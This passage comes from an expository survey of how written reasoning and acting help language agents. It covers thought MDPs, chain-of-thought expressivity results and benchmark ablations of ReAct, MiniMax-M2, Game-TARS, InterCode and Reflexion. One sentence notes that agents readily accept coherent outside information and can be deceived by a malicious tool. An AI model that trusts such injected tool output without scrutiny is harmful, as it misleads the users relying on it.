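The agent could do better by immediately taking the action it would have taken after thinking, so the policy was not optimal. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent can always reach some positive reward. If rewards could be negative, an agent might think forever to put off a penalty.

An agent that is still learning doesn't have an optimal policy, and for such an agent thinking can be worthwhile. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, a procedure that nearly all reinforcement-learning methods of this kind resemble. In each round, it calculates the value of the current policy in every state. It then changes each choice to whatever would be best if the agent followed the current policy afterwards. They prove that if this procedure replaces an action with a thought that leads from τ to τ′, then

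v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

That is, the agent learns to think only where it already contains a better sub-policy for the thought to switch to.

For example, an agent in a corridor earns a reward of 1 on its fifth move to the right, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It always moves left in its current thought state and always moves right in its other one. The value of each course of action is as follows.

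| Course of action | When the reward comes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving left | Never | 0 |
| Think once, then move right five times | On the sixth step | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 |
| Move right five times at once | On the fifth step | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 |

Moving right immediately is best, but the agent can't learn this in one round of policy iteration. If it changes only its next move from left to right, it stays in the bad thought state and turns back on the following move, so the change earns a reward of 0. A single thought leads the agent to make all five correct moves, so policy iteration selects thinking.

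In later rounds, the agent learns to skip the thought, starting near the goal. From one move away, moving right earns 1, while thinking first earns 0.9. Once the agent moves directly from there, moving directly from two moves away earns 0.9, while thinking first earns 0.81. The agent then learns to do the same from positions farther back along the corridor. Hanna and Corrado ran a version with ten positions. The agent relied on the thought after one round, moved directly near the goal after four, and had stopped thinking altogether after ten.

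The discount also determines when the agent should stop thinking and act. If its current sub-policy is worth 0.60 and another thought would switch it to one worth 0.65, then with a discount of 0.9, thinking again is worth only 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, so the agent should act now.

Another of their results comes close to Yao's answer about the boxes. It concerns tasks in which the only reward is for reaching a goal, and the agent has to find the goal by trial and error. Let p₀ be a minimum chance that the agent reaches the goal from its current thought state, p₁ the same for a better thought state, and p_c a minimum chance that the agent picks the thought leading from one to the other. Hanna and Corrado show that thinking lowers an upper bound on how hard the task is to learn if

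p_c · p₁ > p₀

For instance, if p₀ is 1 in 1,000, p₁ is 1 in 10 and p_c is 1 in 20, the product of p₁ and p_c is 1 in 200 and the condition holds. If the useful thought is one of a million equally likely ones, the product is 1 in 10 million and the condition fails. Pretraining can help by raising both the chance of the useful thought and the chance of success after it. The result compares bounds, though, so it doesn't predict how quickly a given agent will learn.

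### Testing the theory with sums and a small grid

Hanna and Corrado apply the model to language by counting as thoughts any text that doesn't affect how a grader judges the answer. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes its reasoning between special markers, and the program that checks its answers ignores that part. According to the theory, reinforcement learning will encourage such text only if it already makes a correct answer more likely.

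Hanna and Corrado looked for this precondition in 11 open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 1,000 sums, each adding five four-digit numbers. When the prompt contained only the sum, no model got more than 7.2% of them right. When the prompt also contained the intermediate steps, accuracy rose to between 28.5% and 96.1%. One model with 7 billion parameters went from 5.1% to 96.1%.

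However, Hanna and Corrado supplied those steps themselves, and all were correct. One prompt began with 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, worked through the partial sums, and ended with 20018 + 6850, so the model had only one addition left to do. The test shows that good thoughts would help these models, but it did not check whether the models would produce them. The researchers also did not train the models further with reinforcement learning.

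The researchers did carry out the whole process in a simpler setting without language. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, controlled an agent on a 5 × 5 grid. At each step, the agent could move or output the letter A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. The researchers pretrained the network to imitate a player that switched goals at random, outputting A before heading for the bottom-right corner and B before heading for the top-left corner. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent a new task, visiting the bottom-right corner and then the top-left one.

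The pretrained agent learned the task much faster when it could output letters than when it could not. It ended up outputting A, going to the bottom right, outputting B and going to the top left. Letters made up about 30% of its actions at first, then settled at about 15%, roughly the share needed for two letters per run. Agents without pretraining never learned the task, whether or not they could output letters.

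The comparison supports Yao's view that thoughts depend on priors, since the letters were useless to an agent that had not learned to associate them with anything. It also shows that thoughts need not be words, and that even moves can serve as thoughts to some extent. The pretrained agent without letters began to learn the task because, after moving down two or three times in a row, it tended to carry on to the bottom right. But the researchers had deliberately built useful associations into the pretraining, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. A language agent would have to get such associations from ordinary text, for a vast range of situations that nobody planned for.

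### Written steps as extra computation

In a thought MDP, thinking brings out a sub-policy that the agent already has. Written steps can also let a model calculate something it could not calculate in one go. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it passes the context through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs another's result has to wait for a later layer. This limits how many calculations can follow one another, however long the problem is. Once the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result and continue from there.

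Suppose a prompt describes a long series of swaps among five cups and asks where each cup ends up. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) discusses the mathematical version, combining permutations of five elements. Researchers widely believe that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this problem for inputs of every length if it must answer immediately. If the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

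Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, prove similar results for two kinds of school mathematics: evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving sets of linear equations. To keep the numbers small, they use arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, as a clock does at 12. If the prime is 7, a model might write

(2 + 3) × (6 − 4) = 5 × (6 − 4) = 5 × 2 = 3

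where the last step takes 10 and subtracts 7. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't give the answer directly for expressions of every length, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length. If it writes out the steps, five layers of constant width are enough for arithmetic and four are enough for equations. Feng and colleagues explain this in terms of "effective depth": each written step sends the results through the same layers again, so the chain of dependent calculations grows with the length of the solution.

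How much a model gains from reasoning in words depends on how many steps it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) measures the number of steps relative to the input length, n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that networks of fixed depth can solve in parallel |
| In proportion to log n | Slightly more at most; it still can't tell in general whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
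| In proportion to n | Anything that a finite-state machine can, such as keeping track of the five cups |
| A polynomial number, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Their main theorem includes the relation

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

For an input of length n, a suitable transformer that writes t(n) steps can solve any problem that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. It does this by imitating the machine, one token per step. The gain from writing steps is limited, because the transformer can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve with about t(n) + log n memory.

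*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, and that transformers with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine.

These results rest on unproven but widely accepted conjectures about which problems are harder than others, and on slightly idealised transformers. They also concern what happens as problems get longer, so they do not explain why a particular model fails to add five numbers of fixed length. Although a polynomial number of steps is enough in theory, Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model that many times is probably impractical.

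A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Experiments by Feng and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. They trained transformers on arithmetic, equations and two standard programming problems, one of which was to count the edits needed to turn one string into another. In most cases, models that had to answer directly were right less than 60% of the time. Models trained on enough worked solutions learned to produce correct solutions step by step, and also did well on longer inputs than they had seen in training. But the researchers supplied the method in the worked solutions, so the models did not have to discover which steps to write.

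### How the two explanations fit together

Extra computation also explains why a real agent may keep thinking when an optimal policy in a thought MDP would not. Hanna and Corrado allow a policy to be any rule, including one that instantly gives the final arrangement of the cups after a thousand swaps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't carry out that rule, so its best available policy may be to write out the steps. In their corridor, the agent could learn to act without its thought because the right move was simple to represent.

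The two explanations also lead to different expectations about which thoughts help. If thoughts work by switching the agent to a better sub-policy, their content matters most, and a single word may be enough, as the letter A was in the grid. If they work by adding computation, the model needs more steps as the problem gets longer, and according to Merrill and Sabharwal a very short chain adds little. The thought "I need a weapon" probably helps mainly by directing the agent to something it knows how to do, while keeping track of the cups mainly requires computation.

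*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* cites evidence that the form of the steps may matter at least as much as their content. Language models do better when the prompt only tells them to think step by step, and even when it includes examples with incorrect reasoning. This fits the idea that writing steps helps because it adds computation. But the errors were in the examples, and a model may learn from a flawed example to write out steps and then reason correctly itself. In the addition test, the content was correct throughout. Neither finding shows that the content of an agent's steps doesn't matter.

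### What the theories leave out

Neither theory explains which thoughts a trained model will write, or whether they will be true. A model can switch to a bad sub-policy even when a good one exists, and a model that misplaces a cup after the third swap will probably carry the mistake through all the later steps.

Hanna and Corrado also assume that the agent can observe everything relevant about the environment's state, and they leave hidden state to future work. In a text game or a kitchen, much of the state is hidden, so an agent may need thoughts to remember what it saw earlier or to decide what to look for next. The results about transformers do not cover an agent that has to find missing facts either, because they concern problems fully described in the input from the start.

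Another limitation of the thought MDP is that it discounts thoughts and actions equally, although writing a sentence may take much less time than crossing a room. Hanna and Corrado suggest a smaller discount for thoughts. If a thought takes 1/k as long as an action, its discount factor could be γ^(1/k). With γ = 0.9 and k = 10, each thought would then reduce the value of later rewards by about 1% instead of 10%, so the agent could think for longer before the discount outweighed the benefit.

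The environment may also change while the agent thinks, and a smaller discount would not solve this problem. A board game or a database of sleep records may stay the same during that time, but traffic keeps moving. The action that was best when the agent started thinking may be wrong by the time it finishes, and a longer chain of reasoning makes this more likely. Hanna and Corrado suggest that future models could let thought and environment states change in parallel, so that an agent can keep acting while it thinks.

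## Whether reasoning in words improves action

If an agent's thoughts help it act, it should do worse without them. Researchers have tested this by deleting an agent's thoughts, moving them, replacing them with empty phrases or changing how often the agent writes them. Thoughts helped in most experiments, but the size of the benefit varied widely. In one fast-moving game, the agent did better without them. The results depend partly on whether developers trained the model to think between actions or only showed it a few examples.

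### A household game and an online shop

Yao and colleagues made the first such comparisons when they introduced ReAct. One used ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated home. The player types commands like "go to coffeetable 1" to reach a goal, such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. A home can have more than 50 locations, and some tasks take even an expert program more than 50 steps. The player sees the objects in a place only after going there, so it helps to know that desk lamps tend to be on desks, shelves or dressers.

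The game has six kinds of task, such as heating an object or putting two objects somewhere. For each kind, the researchers wrote three worked examples containing commands, the game's replies and occasional thoughts. In the thoughts, they split the goal into parts, noted when each part was done, chose the next one or suggested where to look for an object. Each prompt contained two of the three examples in a particular order, which gave six possible prompts for each kind of task. PaLM-540B then played 134 new games, with no fixed schedule for its thoughts.

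To test acting alone, the researchers deleted only the thoughts from the same examples. They also tested an intermediate version, modelled on an earlier robot system called Inner Monologue. Its examples contained frequent thoughts, but these only restated what the agent could observe and what it still had to do.

| Version | Success with the best of six prompts | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 71% | 57% |
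| With thoughts that only restate feedback | 53% | 48% |
| Without thoughts | 45% | Not given |

The best-of-six figures overstate the performance of all three versions, because the researchers could identify the best prompt only after seeing the results. Part of that prompt's lead over the others may be luck, and anyone using the agent on new tasks would have to choose a prompt beforehand. When scores are averaged across the six prompts, the advantage of free thoughts over restated feedback shrinks from 18 points to 9.

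Yao and colleagues report that adding thoughts raised the success rate by 62% in relative terms, averaged over the six prompts. They give no average for acting alone, but this gain would put it at roughly 35%. Even the worst prompt with thoughts scored 48%, higher than the best prompt without them, so the choice of prompt can't explain the whole difference.

The kind of thought mattered more for some tasks than for others. On average, the agent completed 55% of the tasks with a lamp when it could think freely, but only 23% when it could only restate feedback. For heating tasks, the figures were 83% and 60%. For cleaning tasks, the agent did worse when it could think freely, completing 39% compared with 59%. The agent limited to restating feedback often misjudged whether it had finished part of a task and struggled to work out where an object was likely to be.

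The other comparison used WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives an instruction, such as to buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. It must search, open product pages, choose options and buy something. The score is the average share of the requested attributes that the chosen product has, while the success rate counts only purchases that meet every requirement. The test had 500 instructions, and each ReAct prompt contained one example.

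| Shopper | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted agent with thoughts | 66.6 | 40.0% |
| Prompted agent without thoughts | 62.3 | 30.1% |
| Agent trained on 1,012 human demonstrations | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| The same, with added reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

Thoughts raised the score by only 4.3 points but the success rate by 9.9 points, which suggests that they often turned a near match into a full match. For example, when the agent was looking for a space-saving ottoman bench, it noted the available size and colour and judged that the bench fitted the request. Adding thoughts closed about a third of the gap in success rate between the agent and the human experts, who looked at many more products and reworded their searches more often.

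### Empty phrases and unsuitable examples

In these comparisons, the examples with thoughts also gave the model more text to imitate and more hints about how to solve that kind of task. The model might have benefited from the hints without reasoning. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) investigated this in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* by altering the ALFWorld prompts and testing them on four newer models.

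In one version, they collected all the thoughts into a plan at the start of each example. An agent can't know at the start where anything is, so "Now I find a spraybottle" became "Once I find a spraybottle". In another, they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase of the kind people add to prompts to get better answers, with no information about the task. A third version showed two failed commands in each example and gave no guidance about what to do next. Finally, they kept the thoughts but took both examples from a different kind of task.

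| Model | Original prompt | Guidance at the start | Empty phrases | Failed commands, no guidance | Examples from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 43.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 47.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 53.3% | 6.6% |

The three OpenAI models scored 17 to 20 points higher when the guidance came at the start, while Opus did slightly worse. This is evidence against the idea that an agent gains from alternating thoughts with actions, but not against reasoning in words, since a plan at the start is also reasoning in words. Advance planning may also help more in ALFWorld than in most environments. Every heating task has much the same outline: find the object, heat it in the microwave and put it where it belongs. An agent repairing an unfamiliar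 program can't write such a specific plan until it has found the fault.

The results with empty phrases challenge the value of thoughts more directly. Empty phrases worked about as well as real guidance for both GPT-3.5 models, and better for GPT-4, which rose from 14 wins to 22. Opus did worse with them, falling from 34 wins (56.6%) to 18 (30%). To save money, the researchers ran only 60 games with Opus and GPT-4, against 134 with the GPT-3.5 models. Chance could plausibly account for GPT-4's gain, but it is unlikely to explain Opus's larger fall.

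Opus had the highest score with the original prompt, but this does not show that it was the only model to use its thoughts. It still won 53.3% of its games when the examples contained failed commands and no guidance about the next step, so it could apparently do without the guidance. The empty phrases may have misled it. Its score also fell to 30% when the examples explained why the failed commands had failed, so thoughts with real content could be just as damaging.

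Taking both examples from another kind of task was the change that hurt every model, leaving success rates between 0% and 6.6%. Verma and colleagues estimate that up to 80% of the actions are the same across tasks, so an agent that understood the examples should have been able to adapt them. In a further test, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when it had to put two objects somewhere after seeing examples with only one. Its success rate at simply putting an object somewhere fell from 18% to 0% when it saw examples of heating, which include putting an object in a microwave.

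One suitable example was often enough to prevent the collapse. With one example from the right kind of task and one from another kind, Opus scored 60%, but GPT-3.5 Instruct scored only 17.9%. Even with the guidance at the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another kind of task.

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct agents mostly imitate examples that resemble the task, and that their success isn't evidence of an ability to reason. They also found that the command following a thought was invalid 40% of the time with GPT-3.5 Instruct and 80% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Many thoughts just listed every place the agent could visit next. A thought can improve an agent's actions only if the model can act on it, and these models often couldn't.

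Verma and colleagues have stronger evidence that examples matter a great deal than that thoughts matter little. An agent may need a suitable example to succeed at all and still do better when it also writes thoughts. Yao and colleagues tested this by keeping the examples the same and deleting only the thoughts, but the four-model table doesn't include that comparison. The experiments by Verma and colleagues do rule out a more ambitious reading of the ReAct results, that a few written thoughts were enough to give these models a general ability to plan.

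### Models trained to think between actions

In both sets of experiments, the models learned to use thoughts in ALFWorld only from a few examples in the prompt. Many developers now train models to think between actions. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company MiniMax, describes this training for its M2 models. The company generates many runs in which thoughts, actions and observations alternate, keeps those that pass a check suited to the task, and trains the model to imitate them. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing the task, finishing quickly and producing well-structured reasoning during the run.

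This training can teach a model to act on its thoughts. A thought that regularly leads to invalid commands should become rarer, because runs that contain it tend to fail. Nothing corrected such thoughts in the prompted models. An experiment in which GPT-3.5's actions did not follow from its thoughts is therefore weak evidence about a model trained to use them on a huge number of tasks.

MiniMax (2025) tested M2 by deleting its earlier thoughts from the context while keeping its actions and observations. The model still thought before each action.

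The sleep assistant, for example, could still see its query and the records, but it would have to notice the two missing weeks again before writing its answer.

| Test | What the agent does | Earlier thoughts kept | Earlier thoughts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Helps simulated customers using tools | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | Finds obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that require several tools | 75.7 | 67.9 |
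| xBench | Researches questions on the web | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes faults in real software | 69.4 | 67.2 |

Keeping the agent's thoughts helped on all five benchmarks, but the gain ranged from 23 points with simulated customers to 2.2 points in software repair. This may be because much of a coding agent's progress is saved in the environment. It can reread the files it has changed and run the tests again, so it loses less when the harness deletes its thoughts. A customer-service agent may have nowhere else to record that it has ruled out one explanation of a customer's problem.

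The company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, describes the same kind of deletion test but lists software engineering, along with web research, among the tasks with particularly large gains. The published figure for SWE-bench Verified doesn't support the claim about software engineering, though the report may refer to other coding tests or later models.

MiniMax also produced these results itself and published them in a post that recommends its paid service as the best way to preserve M2's thoughts. It doesn't report margins of error or the number of runs. The differences of 12.6 and 23 points are probably too large to be noise, but the 2.2-point difference could be noise.

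Training also makes the result harder to interpret. M2 learned to act in contexts that contained its earlier thoughts, so deleting them creates contexts that were rare or absent in its training. Some of the drop in performance may come from this unfamiliarity. The test shows that M2 depends on its earlier thoughts, but a model trained from the start to work without them might show a smaller drop.

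Keeping every thought also uses up an agent's limited context. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that in later web-research tests of M2.7, the harness discarded all the model's replies and tool results once they filled more than 30% of the maximum context, which let the search continue. Even when earlier thoughts are useful to an agent, freeing the space they take up can be more useful.

### A scratchpad for solving puzzles

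*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) makes a more carefully measured comparison. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Moghe and Chin used DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, with its built-in thinking mode switched off, and did not train it further on the puzzles.

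In the harness, five copies of the model study the example grids and summarise the patterns they find. Five more copies read the summaries and write Python programs that should reproduce the rule. The harness runs each program on the examples, and the system submits up to two answers. The copies that write programs also have a scratchpad tool where they can write thoughts without submitting anything.

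The system solved 57.50% of 400 puzzles with the scratchpad and 51.75% when the researchers removed it from the program writers. This drop of 5.75 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9.0) is unlikely to be due to chance. The scratchpad also raised the average cost from 17 to 25 cents per puzzle. Removing the chance to revise a program after it failed on the examples lowered the score by only 0.75 points, which could easily be noise.

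This experiment probably understates the value of reasoning in words, because the researchers removed only the program writers' scratchpad. The program writers could still explain their reasoning in a field of the form they used to submit a program, and the copies that looked for patterns kept their own scratchpads. The researchers also can't tell whether the scratchpad helped because the model wrote more text or because it could try out ideas before committing to one.

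Reasoning made a larger difference when the model had no harness. Asked to give the answer in a single reply, it solved 15.5% of the puzzles. When the required format included a space for reasoning before the answer, it solved 30.0%, at about twice the cost. A second model, Qwen3-235B, rose from 17.2% to 28.3% on a subset of 99 puzzles. Reasoning may have helped less in the full system because the pattern summaries and test runs already supplied some of what the model would otherwise have had to work out.

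### Thinking always, sometimes or never

An agent can usually stop to think while helping a customer or solving a puzzle, but in an action game an opponent may act in the meantime. *Game-TARS* (2025), a report by ByteDance's AI research group, describes an agent that plays games by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. It acts so often that over 90% of the actions in its training data repeat the one before, as when a player holds down a key to keep walking. A new thought before each of these actions would mostly repeat the previous thought.

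The developers therefore collected examples of occasional thinking by asking human players to voice their thoughts as they played, at three or more important moments each minute. Software transcribed the speech, a language model tidied the text, and the developers matched each thought to the action it seemed to explain. Each action took 50 to 100 milliseconds, so a minute of play contained 600 to 1,200 actions. If a player spoke three times in that minute, hundreds of actions had no thought attached. Further training encouraged the agent to save its thoughts for important decisions.

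The developers compared this approach with never thinking and with thinking at every step. The comparison included Minecraft, the shooting game Doom, a racing game, and 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together.

| Measure | Never thinks | Thinks at every step | Thinks sparingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, success rate | 55% | 45% | 63% |
| Doom, reward | 13.2 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
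| Racing game, seconds to the first checkpoint (lower is better) | 12.4 | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| 2048, score | 445 | 986 | 924 |
| Average tokens per step | 22 | 68 | 37 |

In the game 2048, thinking at every step more than doubled the score. A careless move can block the board many turns later, and an agent free to choose when to think did so before every move. In Doom, thinking at every step nearly halved the reward, and even occasional thinking lowered it a little. In Minecraft, which involves both long plans and routine movement, the agent did best when it worked out at the start which materials it needed and then gathered them without planning again.

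Delay only partly explains why constant thinking did harm. The developers found that an agent that thought at every step sometimes stopped early because it wrongly concluded that it had reached its goal. An agent that writes more thoughts has more chances to make this mistake.

Because the model was slow to respond, the developers paused their browser games while it worked out what to do. The 9.3 seconds the agent took to reach the racing checkpoint therefore excludes the model's response time. The result shows that occasional thoughts led to better driving decisions, but it doesn't show that the agent could make them quickly enough to drive a car that keeps moving. The report also gives no margins of error for the comparison, so smaller differences, such as 924 against 986 in the game 2048, may mean little.

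### When a good plan isn't enough

Some tasks require both a sensible plan and precise movements, and an agent may be much better at one than the other. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that can read text and images. The models controlled an agent in simulated rooms and had to specify each movement exactly, such as how many metres to walk or how many degrees to turn.

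To test planning, the researchers replaced these movements with ready-made functions that took the agent to its destination. The commercial models generally succeeded more than half the time. When the models had to control the movements themselves, the best success rate at fetching an object and putting it somewhere was 38.3%. Another task required the agent to find an object, walk up to it and turn until the object was exactly centred in its view. OpenAI's o3 did best, at 34.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 never succeeded.

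A model can know that it should go to the fridge, open it and take out an apple, but still stop too far away or face the wrong direction. More detailed thoughts about the plan wouldn't correct that error. Thoughts might help with the movement itself if the model used them to estimate an angle. OpenAI trained o3 to reason before it answers, and it did far better at centring objects than the older GPT-4o, which succeeded 0.65% of the time. But the two models differ in many other ways, including how well they interpret images, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the reasoning contributed.

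### Which tasks gain and which lose

Thoughts seem to help most when the right action depends on something the latest observation doesn't show. In ALFWorld, this might be the likely location of a lamp or the next part of the task. In 2048, it is the state of the board several moves ahead. For a customer-service agent, it may be a conclusion from earlier in the conversation. When the latest observation makes the right response clear, as it often does in Doom, a thought adds little and may cause a delay or a mistake.

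Software repair can take many steps, but M2 did almost as well at it without its earlier thoughts. The length of a task may matter less than whether the agent can recover what it needs from the environment.

The argument that language, reasoning and action make up for one another's weaknesses includes the claim that reasoning improves action. These results support a limited version of that claim, in which written thoughts improve many actions that call for planning or memory but don't improve action in general. An agent meant to handle tasks of both kinds, those where thoughts help and those where they don't, has to recognise when a thought is worth writing. *Game-TARS* provides some evidence that a model can learn this from people playing games, because their pauses and comments show which decisions were difficult.

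It is uncertain how far the results apply to the best current agents, because PaLM-540B, Claude 3 Opus and MiniMax-M2 are all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model may write better thoughts and follow them more consistently, which would make writing them more useful. But it may also choose well without writing anything in cases where a weaker model had to reason step by step, just as the agent in Hanna and Corrado's corridor acted without written thoughts once it had learned the way.

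## What acting adds to reasoning

Acting gives an agent new information from its environment, which it can use in three ways. It can find out something it doesn't know, as when the sleep assistant looks up which tables exist in the database. It can test something it believes, as when the assistant runs a query and gets an error because it had a column name wrong. It can also learn from a failed attempt and do better on the next one. A single observation may be useful in all three ways, but experiments with Wikipedia, databases and repeated attempts give some idea of how much each one helps.

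### Looking up missing facts

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on two benchmarks based on Wikipedia, HotpotQA and FEVER. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two passages. For example, to find which role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* was best known for, the agent has to look up the film's cast and then the actor's part in the sitcom. In FEVER, the agent reads a claim and decides whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or contains too little information to tell.

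The researchers gave PaLM-540B only the question or claim. With ReAct, it could search for a page and read the first five sentences, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or submit an answer. They kept the search tool weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look up. For comparison, they removed either the actions from the worked examples in the prompt, leaving only reasoning, or the thoughts, leaving only searching.

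| Method | HotpotQA, exact answers | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reason only | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Search only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| Reason and search (ReAct) | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Reason only, majority vote of 21 attempts | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct, with the vote as a fallback | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| The vote, with ReAct as a fallback | 34.2% | 64.6% |

ReAct, which adds search to reasoning, was 4.6 points more accurate than reasoning alone on FEVER, where a claim may be wrong in only one small detail, but 2 points less accurate on HotpotQA. To find out why, the researchers read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs from each method. Invented facts caused 56% of failures when the model only reasoned, and none when it could also search. But with search, reasoning errors rose from 16% of failures to 47%, and searches that returned nothing useful caused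 another 23%.

These percentages are shares of the failures, and both methods failed on about seven questions in ten. Out of 100 questions, reasoning alone would get roughly 40 wrong by inventing facts and 11 by reasoning badly. ReAct would get about 34 wrong by reasoning badly and 17 through useless searches. Each method would also have about 20 correct answers marked wrong because they didn't match the official wording, so both were better than their scores suggest.

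Many of ReAct's reasoning errors came from repeating the same thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues also blame the fixed cycle of thought, action and observation, which left the model less freedom to organise its reasoning. Part of the increase in reasoning errors may arise because an agent that doesn't invent the first fact it needs has more steps left in which to make a mistake.

Search made correct answers more trustworthy. When the model only reasoned, 14% of its correct answers rested on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 6% for ReAct, which also searched. The two methods also failed on different questions, so combining them worked best. One combination started with ReAct and, if it had not answered within a set number of steps, switched to a majority vote among 21 reasoning-only attempts. The other started with the vote and switched to ReAct when fewer than half of the attempts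 agreed, a sign that the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

Search helped more after training. When Yao and colleagues trained smaller PaLM models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best of the four basic methods. A trained model with 8 billion parameters using ReAct beat a 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four. They suggest that training a model on answers or reasoning alone teaches it to memorise facts, some of them false, while training it to search teaches a skill it can use on other questions.

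An agent that looks things up has to rely on its source. In *Language agents*, Su reports that models readily accept outside information that contradicts what they learned in pretraining, as long as it is coherent and convincing. This helps when the model's knowledge is out of date, but it also makes the agent easy to deceive with a malicious tool.

### Testing a guess

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) tested models on answering questions with SQL queries and carrying out instructions with Linux terminal commands. The model had either a single attempt or up to ten, in which case it could read the output of each before making the next.

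| Task and model | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SQL, GPT-4 | 9.1% | 73.7% |
| SQL, GPT-3.5 | 10.5% | 47.3% |
| SQL, GPT-3.5, with the tables described in the question | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Linux, GPT-4 | 34.0% | 48.5% |
| Linux, GPT-3.5 | 34.5% | 46.5% |

Much of GPT-4's rise from 9.1% to 73.7% probably comes from finding missing information rather than from trial and error. The models weren't given the table names. For a question about how many countries each continent had, GPT-3.5 queried a table named "continent" and got an error because no such table existed. It then listed the tables and found one named "continents". With a single attempt, it would have had to guess the name correctly.

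When the researchers described the tables in the question, GPT-3.5's gain from extra attempts shrank from 37 points to 5. The 5-point gain is a better estimate of what testing a query adds than the 37-point gain, although the model could also have used its extra attempts to look at individual records. The researchers did not report the same comparison for GPT-4.

The runs with ten attempts also ended as soon as the output was correct, so the model never had to recognise a right answer, as a real agent would. In another version, GPT-3.5 wrote ReAct thoughts and decided for itself when to submit. It scored 58.7% on SQL, higher than with the automatic stop, but only 20.5% on Linux, well below its score with a single attempt.

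An agent can use an observation to check its work only if it can tell what the observation means. A missing table produces a clear error, but a wrong Linux command may run without one. In one run, GPT-3.5's first four commands produced output without an error but gave wrong answers, and the model used up its ten attempts without finding the mistake. Yang and colleagues found that success levelled off in later attempts, as models repeated earlier commands or changed them only slightly.

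### Learning from a failed attempt

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a failed attempt changes the model's weights. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) keeps the weights fixed and instead gives the agent a memory, m, of what went wrong. After each failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt and adds a short criticism to m, which holds one to three of these notes. The agent then starts the task again, using the policy π(a | c, m).

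In one household game, the agent had to examine a mug using a desk lamp. It saw both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its note on the failure, the agent wrongly blamed looking for the mug before the lamp. But it also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, which was all it needed to succeed on the second attempt.

With these notes, a ReAct agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games over repeated attempts. Without them, it stopped improving after six or seven attempts. On 100 HotpotQA questions, Reflexion raised a GPT-4 agent's score from 39% to 51%. The researchers told the agent after each attempt whether its answer was correct and let it retry only the questions it had got wrong, so its score could only go up. But retrying without notes fixed none of the wrong answers. In a reasoning test with the relevant passages supplied,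 the agent scored 8 points higher with notes than when it was shown only its previous attempt.

On programming tasks, the agent wrote its own tests, ran them and reflected on any failures. The researchers tested the agent on 50 difficult problems in the programming language Rust, removing each part in turn.

| Runs its own tests | Writes a criticism | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
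| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

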